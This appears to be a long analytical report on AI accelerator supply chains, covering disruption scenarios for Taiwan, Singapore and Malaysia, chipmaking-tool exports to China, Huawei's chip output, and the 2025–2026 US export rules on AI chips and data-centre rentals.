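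Other suppliers could replace only a little of the output. TSMC's first Arizona fab could keep making processors, but the company has been flying the wafers to Taiwan for packaging because all its own packaging capacity is there. Amkor does some similar packaging in South Korea. Samsung can make advanced processors, HBM and packages, but a customer would normally need a year or more to adapt a complex chip designed for TSMC's process to Samsung's.

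In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundry capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC has grown much larger since then, so the cost would now be higher. A shorter interruption would be much less serious. After a powerful earthquake in April 2024, TSMC restored more than 70% of its fab tools within ten hours.

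Singapore and Malaysia could do little to fill the gap. From 2027 Micron could use its Singapore plant to stack DRAM from Hiroshima if its Taichung packaging lines stopped. That would make the memory supply safer, but there would be few processors to join the stacks to. Fabs in Singapore could make interposers, but they too would have few processors to go with them. Data centres could keep using the accelerators they already had, so the world would lose growth in AI compute long before it lost much existing capacity.

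### If production stopped in Singapore and Malaysia

In its first weeks, the same six-month closure in Singapore and Malaysia would hardly affect the number of new accelerators, because Micron doesn't yet produce HBM in Singapore and Nvidia's main processor suppliers are elsewhere. It would affect the supply of other server parts first, then that of finished servers.

Micron would lose most of its flash production. Other makers could not fully replace the lost output, perhaps an eighth of world supply, during a shortage. A new fab would take years, and Micron's Singapore fab will have taken about two and a half from groundbreaking to first wafers. Data-centre companies could probably outbid phone and laptop makers for the remaining flash, so AI servers would cost more, but much of the shortage would fall on cheaper products.

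A shortage of power-control chips could cause more trouble than you would expect from their price. In August 2021, Covid outbreaks disrupted chip packaging in Malaysia, and Ford temporarily stopped making pickup trucks at a plant in Missouri because it couldn't get one part. A server maker that depended on a single factory in Singapore could face a similar delay. Switching to a chip it has already approved might take weeks, while approving a new one could take six months or more.

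Server assembly would recover fastest because contract manufacturers could move orders to Taiwan, Mexico or the United States. They would need space, power and trained workers, but not a new chip process.

| | Closure in Taiwan | Closure in Singapore and Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Main losses | Advanced processors, CoWoS packaging and testing | Flash, power-control chips and some server assembly |
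| Likely cover from stocks | Weeks to a few months | Weeks to a few months, depending on the part |
| Main second sources | Samsung, Intel, Amkor and TSMC's Arizona fab | Flash makers in Japan, South Korea and China; mature fabs in many countries |
| Time to replace | A year or more for one chip design; at least three years for all foundry capacity | Weeks for assembly; months for many parts; years for flash fabs |
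| New accelerators in early 2027 | Severe fall | Little direct loss, but some servers delayed |

The stock and replacement times in the table are partly inferences from current shortages and normal industry practice. They would depend on the cause of the closure. Companies can move finished parts out before a political crisis, for example, but not before an earthquake.

The new plants make the hubs more useful to the AI industry, so a closure there would do more damage in 2028 than now. If Singapore had by then added 9% to world HBM supply, as in the earlier example, and nothing else had changed, it would account for about 8% of the total (9 ÷ 109). Losing that supply could reduce accelerator output by a similar amount. Intel's customers would also lose packaging in Penang.

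### What TSMC's plants in the United States change

TSMC's American fabs address the part of the Taiwan risk that the hubs can't. The company has finished building its second Arizona fab and is installing the tools. It expects to start mass-producing 3-nanometre chips there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. Its second fab in Japan should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028. TSMC is also considering sites elsewhere in the United States, including Texas.

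More processor wafers from Arizona would help relieve a shortage, but Nvidia would still depend on Taiwan as long as its chips were packaged there. Analysts expect much of TSMC's expansion of CoWoS packaging through 2028 to be in Arizona. Amkor also plans to start packaging chips in Arizona in 2028, and GlobalFoundries expects to increase US production of interposers for TSMC from the first half of that year.

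By late 2028, a company might be able to make an accelerator without sending it through Taiwan. TSMC could make the processor in Arizona, SK hynix could supply the HBM from South Korea, and Amkor could package the two together in Arizona on an interposer from GlobalFoundries. This is an inference from the companies' schedules, and a delay at any of those plants or a lack of substrates could prevent it. The volume would also be much smaller than Taiwan's.

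TSMC is still expanding mostly in Taiwan, where it plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six plants abroad. It is also increasing production of its newest chips, the 2-nanometre generation, in Taiwan. If Nvidia moves its next accelerators to a newer process before TSMC brings that process to Arizona, Nvidia will again depend on Taiwan for them.

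TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, expects overseas fabs to reduce the company's gross margin by three to four percentage points in the next few years, up from nearly two in 2026. A reduction of that size would cost TSMC $5–7 billion a year, based on the roughly $176 billion in 2026 revenue that its growth forecast implies. Customers and governments have so far been willing to help cover this cost in the United States and Japan.

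Singapore could contribute to AI chip production outside Taiwan by stacking DRAM that Micron makes in Japan or the United States. Nvidia would then have another source of memory if SK hynix or Samsung had problems. Nvidia would still need a processor made in Arizona or Japan, and a packaging plant that could join it to the memory.

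## Chipmaking tools sold to China from the hubs, and China's capacity to export AI chips

Singapore and Malaysia also make machines for other countries' chip factories, and China is a large customer. In 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking tools from Singapore, up more than 17% from 2024, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than twice the 2024 figure. Direct imports from the United States fell by over a third to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to the analysis of Chinese customs data in Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

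The figures for chipmaking tools sold to China from the hubs mostly reflect where American toolmakers have built factories, rather than an effort to escape US export controls. How much these tools help China make AI chips depends on its access to advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the hubs don't sell it. Shortages of both also limit how many AI chips China could offer to buyers whom Washington turns away.

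### What the customs figures measure

The three largest American toolmakers all have plants in the hubs. Lam Research's biggest factory, at 800,000 square feet, is in Batu Kawan, Penang. Applied Materials opened a $450 million plant in Singapore in early 2024, and KLA is expanding its Singapore site to 420,000 square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

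Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the companies expanded in the region to serve customers outside the United States. He said Lam needed more capacity than its American plants could provide. China's temporary duties on American goods in 2025 gave the companies another reason to ship from Asia.

Customs records list the country a machine came from, which may not be its maker's home country. An etching machine that Lam builds in Penang counts as Malaysian, as does a packaging tool that the Dutch company Besi builds in Malaysia. The published totals also don't separate old types of machine from new ones, or Chinese-owned buyers from foreign-owned fabs in China such as Samsung's.

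Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. China imported only $11.1 billion of chipmaking tools from Singapore, Malaysia and the United States, even including other companies' machines. Part of the difference is probably maintenance work and shipments from other countries, and the companies' financial years don't match the calendar year. Direct American shipments greatly understate how much China still buys from American companies.

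China's imports of chipmaking tools from Singapore and Malaysia rose by at least $2.5 billion in 2025, while direct American shipments fell by only about $1 billion. Production moving from the United States to these hubs could therefore explain less than half of the increase. The rest must have come from new sales or from other companies and countries.

### Lawful sales and diversion

US rules still apply to a machine built in Penang. If Lam may sell an etching machine from California to a Chinese maker of 28-nanometre chips without a licence, it can generally do the same from Penang. If it needs a licence to supply one of SMIC's advanced production lines, it needs one from either place. Diversion means that a controlled item reaches a buyer or use that the rules forbid, as would happen if the 28-nanometre chipmaker secretly passed its machine on to SMIC.

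The companies' results suggest that the controls still affect them. Applied Materials' finance chief, Brice Hill, said US restrictions had closed off roughly 10% of the Chinese market in the 2024 financial year and more than double that in 2025. China's share of revenue fell from 37% to 30% at Applied Materials, from 42% to 34% at Lam and from 43% to 33% at KLA. Weaker Chinese demand may explain some of this, since China's share of system sales at the Dutch toolmaker ASML fell by a similar amount. But Applied Materials' losses from the controls grew even though it was making tools in Singapore throughout.

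Lawful sales can help China make advanced chips. Fabs use many of the same kinds of etching and deposition machines for mature and advanced chips. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies also take consumable parts from one machine to repair another. Supporters of tighter controls can therefore object to sales from Singapore without alleging smuggling.

The pending Match Act would restrict more of these lawful sales. As proposed in April, it would ban exports of immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools to China, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Sees Record 2025 Chip Tool Imports from Singapore, Malaysia* (2026). Lam is a leading maker of cryogenic etching tools, so the ban could also reduce Malaysia's exports. Bernstein analysts warned that the proposal could make it nearly impossible to maintain some machines already in Chinese fabs.

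### Japan, the Netherlands and China's own toolmakers

Japan and the Netherlands remain China's main foreign sources of chipmaking tools. From 2020 to 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of these tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands, an average of $7 billion and $5.8 billion a year, respectively. Its imports from Singapore in 2025 were close to the Dutch yearly average.

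The type of machine sold to China matters more than total sales. Only ASML and Japan's Canon and Nikon make commercially viable lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. China could buy most deposition and etching machines from several suppliers, including its own companies, so losing those from Singapore would probably hurt it less than losing ASML's machines.

Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly. Naura, the largest, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue in all of 2020. Li (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that toolmakers' orders reached a record in 2026 and extend into 2027, although late component deliveries could delay revenue. American suppliers can't sell parts freely to toolmakers on the US Entity List, but Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce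 Department official, says European and Japanese companies can often replace them.

Chinese tools make up about 35% of the machines installed in China's fabs but only 23% of what Chinese companies spend on new ones, according to a Chinese research firm cited in 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. This is probably because Chinese machines are cheaper and do simpler jobs. Tom's Hardware puts the Chinese share at about 18% for lithography tools overall and zero for EUV machines.

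This growth in tool sales may reduce the hubs' chip sales to China, because China can use the machines to replace chips it buys from Singapore and Malaysia. China's chip imports from South-east Asia have fallen by almost 22% since their 2021 peak as the country makes more of its own, according to Lowy Institute's *Southeast Asia's semiconductor lifeline under threat amid regional rivalry*.

### What Chinese fabs can make with these tools

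SMIC makes Huawei's newest AI processors without EUV machines. It prints the finest layers in several passes on older lithography machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for faults. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch expects SMIC to remain at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade.

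Faults ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. Suppose 70% of dies work when each covers 137 square millimetres, about the size of a Huawei phone processor. At the same density of faults, the share of larger dies that work is 0.7 raised to the power of the die's area divided by 137, which is 35% for dies of 400 square millimetres and 18% for dies of 665.

Those are roughly the die sizes in Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, and the older Ascend 910C. Each chip has two dies. In this example, SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working dies from a wafer by making the smaller ones, which is probably why Huawei shrank them.

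Even so, processor wafers are probably not the main limit on Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would be able to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives more weight to SMIC's poor yields and limited capacity. Both could be right at different times, because processor wafers could become the limit again if Huawei's chips used a more plentiful kind of memory.

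HBM is harder to get. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. As of November, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has sent chip designers samples of a fairly recent type of HBM, but only 20–30% of them work, compared with about 70% at SK hynix.

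China can buy some of the machines it needs to stack memory. Epoch AI finds that US controls don't cover the tools that align and bond chips, but cover those that fill the vertical connections with copper. The controls also cover Lam's machines for etching the holes for those connections, but not those of Japan's Tokyo Electron. A Chinese company that can't buy Lam's machine from Penang may therefore be able to buy a Japanese one, which makes the hubs look less like the weak point in the controls.

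### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reached this figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source and dividing that by the amount in each type of chip. It then converted the chips into H100 equivalents, which compare their peak arithmetic speed with the H100's.

| Chip and source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100 equivalents per chip | Total H100 equivalents |
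|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, with slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

Epoch AI's total implies the figure per chip for the 910C. The group expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the extremes of the estimate's range.

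Some of the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated smuggled HBM by dividing unusual increases in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and it calls the result highly speculative. Its figure for Chinese HBM may be too high, since CXMT planned only limited production of its latest HBM by the end of 2026. But removing all the chips that depend on Chinese HBM would only reduce Huawei's output from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's.

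Other figures are broadly consistent with this estimate:

- **Huawei's sales forecast.** The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.
- **SemiAnalysis' count of processor dies.** It put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, largely from a stockpile of 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, as The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports.
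- **Installed systems.** In September 2026 Huawei had installed more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems, according to Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). At up to 384 chips each, that is about 384,000 chips, well within the number of 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei has made.

In 2025 Huawei planned to make about 1.6 million dies for 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At two dies per chip, that would be only 800,000 chips. Huawei may have raised its plans, but the lower earlier plan is a reason to treat 1.5 million as uncertain.

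Other Chinese designers add modestly to Huawei's output. Cambricon, one of the largest, aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but it also needs SMIC's wafers and scarce HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which would put China's total at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's output.

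Huawei's output may not grow much once the stockpile is gone. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12–18 million in 2030. China might then have many chips to export, although Nvidia's would probably be much faster.

### Could buyers who lose access to Nvidia use Huawei instead?

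The November 2026 rule made this a practical problem for data centres in South-east Asia. After it took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). American companies had warned that buyers in this position would turn to China.

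Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, The Tech Portal reports. That would buy 160,000 H100-class chips at $30,000 each, or 120,000 of the newer B300s at $40,000 each (equivalent to about 300,000 H100s). Replacing Megaspeed's purchases would therefore take 80,000–150,000 H100 equivalents a year, or 9–17% of Huawei's estimated output in 2026.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China and had no plans for a full international expansion (Huawei, 2026). Its chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects six or seven Chinese developers to train very large AI models over the next two years, each on a system roughly as big as the 256,000-chip cluster Huawei is now testing. Six such clusters would need about 1.5 million chips, a full year of Huawei's production. Huawei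 benefits from making its products sound sought after, but its small sales abroad are consistent with these statements.

Price is another obstacle. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's Ascend 950DT would cost about $20,000, but Reuters has reported that the HBM shortage pushed the price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has 6.75 times the peak arithmetic speed at low precision. At the price Reuters reported, the same speed costs more than six times as much from Huawei. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so its customers usually get closer to the advertised speed.

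Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for a buyer who wants to run a finished AI model. The speed of generating text depends heavily on how quickly a chip reads its memory, and Huawei's 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also designed its V4 model to run well on Huawei's chips. A Malaysian ministry that wants a chatbot for its staff could therefore find Huawei's chips good enough, especially if it can't buy Nvidia's.

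Analysts mostly expect other buyers to make up for the lost Nvidia sales. Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, thinks demand for data centres in Malaysia will shift towards American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*. Malaysia would then keep adding Nvidia chips, but American companies would own more of them.

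### Huawei's sales in South-east Asia and the Gulf

Huawei had no confirmed export sales of Ascend chips as of August 2026, after more than a year of trying. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2025 the company offered buyers in the Gulf and South-east Asia a couple of thousand processors of its second-best model, because it couldn't make enough of the 910C. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

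In August Huawei bid to supply 2,008 chips for government data centres in Egypt. Together they would provide about as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, or four to six of its 72-chip racks. The following month Xu said Huawei was supplying a "quite limited" volume to several countries with strong demand, but he didn't name them. Some chips may therefore be in use abroad without a public announcement.

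Nvidia's business in these regions is much larger. In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The conversions in the table are approximate and use peak arithmetic speed.

| Sale or offer | Number of chips | H100 equivalents | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Gulf and South-east Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand | Under 1,600 | No confirmed sale |
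| Huawei, Egypt, 2026 | 2,008 | About 1,000 | Bid |
| Huawei, Malaysian government project | Not known | At most about 20,000 | Under consideration in September 2026 |
| Nvidia, Megaspeed, over two years | About 120,000–160,000 | 160,000–300,000 | Bought |
| Nvidia, G42 and Humain | Up to 70,000 | Up to 175,000 | Approved in November 2025 |

Malaysia could become Huawei's first important government customer abroad. In September it was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a government-controlled AI cloud with a budget of RM2 billion (about $494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The table is based on Malaysia spending the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, which would buy about 25,000. The real number would be lower because the budget also has to cover the rest of the project.

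Even 25,000 chips would be less than 2% of Huawei's estimated output in 2026, so Huawei could supply them if it or the Chinese government considered a foothold in Malaysia important enough. But the 910C depends on stockpiled HBM, and each chip sold to Malaysia would leave one fewer for Chinese customers.

The United States is competing for the same project. On 18 November Malaysia's communications regulator said Washington would offer $50 million in support and that American companies might take part, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. Malaysia will still choose the suppliers, so Huawei's interest may have helped the country get a better American offer, even if Malaysia never buys an Ascend chip.

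## AI chips in the hubs' data centres and who may use them

The chips for Malaysia's government AI cloud will come from abroad whichever company supplies it, like the other accelerators in the country's data centres. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some buyers may have been stocking up before a US rule that was due in May, and some of the servers may have gone on to other countries.

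A country can host far more AI compute than it could manufacture, because finished servers are easy to ship and a data centre mainly needs electricity. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts. If cooling and other equipment add 20%, each rack needs 156 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 640 racks, or 46,000 chips.

An AI chip in Johor may belong to an American cloud company and be used by a customer in Shanghai. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of leading AI models don't own the chips they use. US rules treat a chip's location, owner and user separately, so a data centre may be allowed to buy a chip but not to rent it to a Chinese company.

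The hubs still hold a modest share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries, including those in Europe, the Gulf and South-east Asia as well as Japan, share the remaining 18%.

### Johor, Singapore and the Gulf

Malaysia has approved RM385.7 billion (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. That is about six times the cost of Singapore's three recent mature-chip fabs, although companies have not yet built all of it. Johor has attracted much of the investment, and by mid-2025 the state had approved 42 data-centre projects worth about RM183 billion. Its land is cheaper than Singapore's, and it is close enough to serve customers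 in Singapore with little delay.

Singapore has less room to grow. In 2024 its government counted more than 70 data centres with over 1,400 megawatts of capacity, and planned to allow at least 300 megawatts more. Much of this capacity runs ordinary business software and websites, so total capacity is a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

The Gulf has fewer projects, but some are very large. The planned Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi would use a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly 460,000 Blackwell chips. Microsoft received US permission in 2025 to send tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, and said this would allow it to spend $7.9 billion there, according to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE*. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment in the Gulf.

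Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, based on where Nvidia sent its bills. Only about 1% of the chips are in use there, so the billing figures overstate its share by a factor of about 20. For example, if an American cloud company buys servers through a subsidiary in Singapore and a Taiwanese manufacturer ships them straight to Ohio, the sale still counts towards Singapore's total.

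The new US licence requirement for Singapore depends on where the chips go, so a shipment to Ohio would not need a licence. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expects the rule to reduce the volume of chips passing through Singapore, but thinks the country can manage that. He is more worried about the chips that local companies and data centres use, HeadTopics reports.

### The rules from January 2025 to July 2026

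Until 2025, a Singaporean or Malaysian company could generally buy advanced AI chips without a US licence, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have ended that by requiring licences worldwide. It exempted 18 close allies and partners and set limits on the computing power that most other countries could import.

A country in the middle group could double its limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through an agreement with the US government, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Small orders were exempt, and each buyer could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 Nvidia H100s.

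The rule also restricted where large cloud companies could put their advanced chips. A company with the broadest approval had to keep at least 75% of them in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Microsoft could therefore have expanded in Johor only if it also built much more at home.

On 13 May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. For the next 18 months, most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia again needed no licence. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* says this gap let data centres in countries such as Singapore add capacity that Chinese companies could rent.

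In January 2026 the United States began reviewing sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Exporters had to show, among other things, that a sale would not reduce the chip production available to American customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the policy could allow the sale of up to a million chips, and the government had approved nearly 900,000 by the end of May.

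*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this policy could shrink the performance gap between the chips the United States withholds from China and those it allows, from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A Chinese company that can buy H200s at home has less reason to rent them in Malaysia, but it still has a reason to rent Blackwell chips, which it can't legally import.

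The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next clarified, in guidance of 31 May 2026, that the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. Some exporters had thought that BIS suspended it when it shelved the Diffusion Rule. Exporters therefore still have to check where a buyer's parent company is, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

BIS's guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators that were otherwise following the rules to keep using and repairing their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance also left a large loophole, because a Chinese company that could not buy chips for use in Malaysia could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

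### Licences for five countries and special terms for the Emirates

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts both purchases and rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS will decide case by case. It will consider how well the destination country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026).

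No licence is needed if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the beneficiaries. The supplier must send BIS a monthly report listing the number and type of chips, their TPP and destination, and the companies involved. BIS should learn from these reports where American companies put their chips, but not which customers rent them.

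The United Arab Emirates has better terms. In July 2026 BIS moved it into one of the most favoured groups of countries, citing its military partnership with the United States and its export controls. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the Emirati government, two local AI companies and certain American companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Other buyers there still need one, but BIS reviews their applications with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman.

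The two local companies are G42 and Core42, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep their approval. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the approved American companies. The Emirates has also promised to match its investment in AI data centres at home with investment in the United States.

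The limits on renting apply everywhere, including in allied countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre where companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo have access to more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale points out that American-run data centres are not exempt, and approval in the Emirates does not override the limits either.

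| Data-centre operator | Licence to receive advanced chips | Licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Johor | No, but its supplier must report monthly | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Johor | Yes, case by case | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company in Johor | Yes, and BIS will usually refuse | Yes |
| G42 in Abu Dhabi | No, until at least April 2027 | Yes |
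| German company in Germany | No | Yes |

The limits also cover some work for customers that are not Chinese. If a Singaporean company rents chips in Malaysia to train a model for a company in Shanghai, that computing can count towards the threshold. Holland & Knight says the same applies to a customer that supplies AI models to a Chinese company. Data centre operators will therefore have to check what some customers are doing as well as who owns them.

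### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes about 758 of them to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. It takes far fewer newer chips.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 215 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

The figures for the newer chips are calculated from their advertised speeds. A B300, for example, performs about 14,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and multiplying 14,000 by the 4 bits gives 56,000. The figure for Rubin uses its advertised speed for training models. If BIS used the higher speed that Nvidia gives for running models, about 60 chips would reach the threshold. Rubin chips come in racks of 72, so a data centre could serve Chinese companies with roughly one rack before it needed a licence.

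The threshold applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so ten companies renting 76 H100s each would just exceed it, with 760 in total. BIS also counts separate data centres as one if they share work as a single system. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence.

Leading AI developers use far larger systems. The American developer xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, about 132 times the threshold, and has since built a bigger one. Also in 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s, about 21 times the threshold.

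Smaller systems can still train useful models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. The same training would take about five months on 757 H800s, which is just below the threshold. The rule is therefore likely to make it hard to train a leading model in any one rented data centre, while still allowing customers to run experiments, train smaller models and use finished ones.

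### The deadline for existing data centres

Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue without one, they face future export restrictions. The rule doesn't define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so an operator might not know exactly what it is applying for.

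Chips that a company installed years ago can come under the rule without moving. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies and 500 to a Malaysian bank. If the bank leaves and Chinese customers rent 300 of its chips, bringing their total to 800, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Servers already on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

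BIS also now claims that some earlier rentals were illegal. It says an older rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the centre's computing power. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, however, says that overseas data centres could legally provide computing to Chinese technology companies before the new rule.

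That older rule can affect a data centre below the new threshold. If a Chinese company used 600 of an operator's 1,000 H100s, it would have less than 12 million TPP but 60% of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects significant but contestable, and the law will remain unclear until BIS brings a case or a court rules on one.

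### How many chips have gone to China illegally?

Nobody has a complete count of smuggled chips. The best-documented estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's at the time, excluding chips China rented abroad.

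Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways and combined the results, giving more weight to the first:

- **Chips leaving lawful channels.** Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced the figure for claims that might be false and increased it for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of 530,000.
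- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use those sellers. This gave a median of 700,000.

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend heavily on the share that investigators are assumed to catch. If they have confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 200,000 at a detection rate of 50%, 400,000 at 25% and a million at 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

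Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. One is the prosecution of people associated with the American server maker Supermicro, which involves about $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, which prosecutors have not charged. If either allegation is wrong or greatly exaggerated, the estimate could fall a lot.

Other researchers have reached broadly similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to the end of 2025.

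| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
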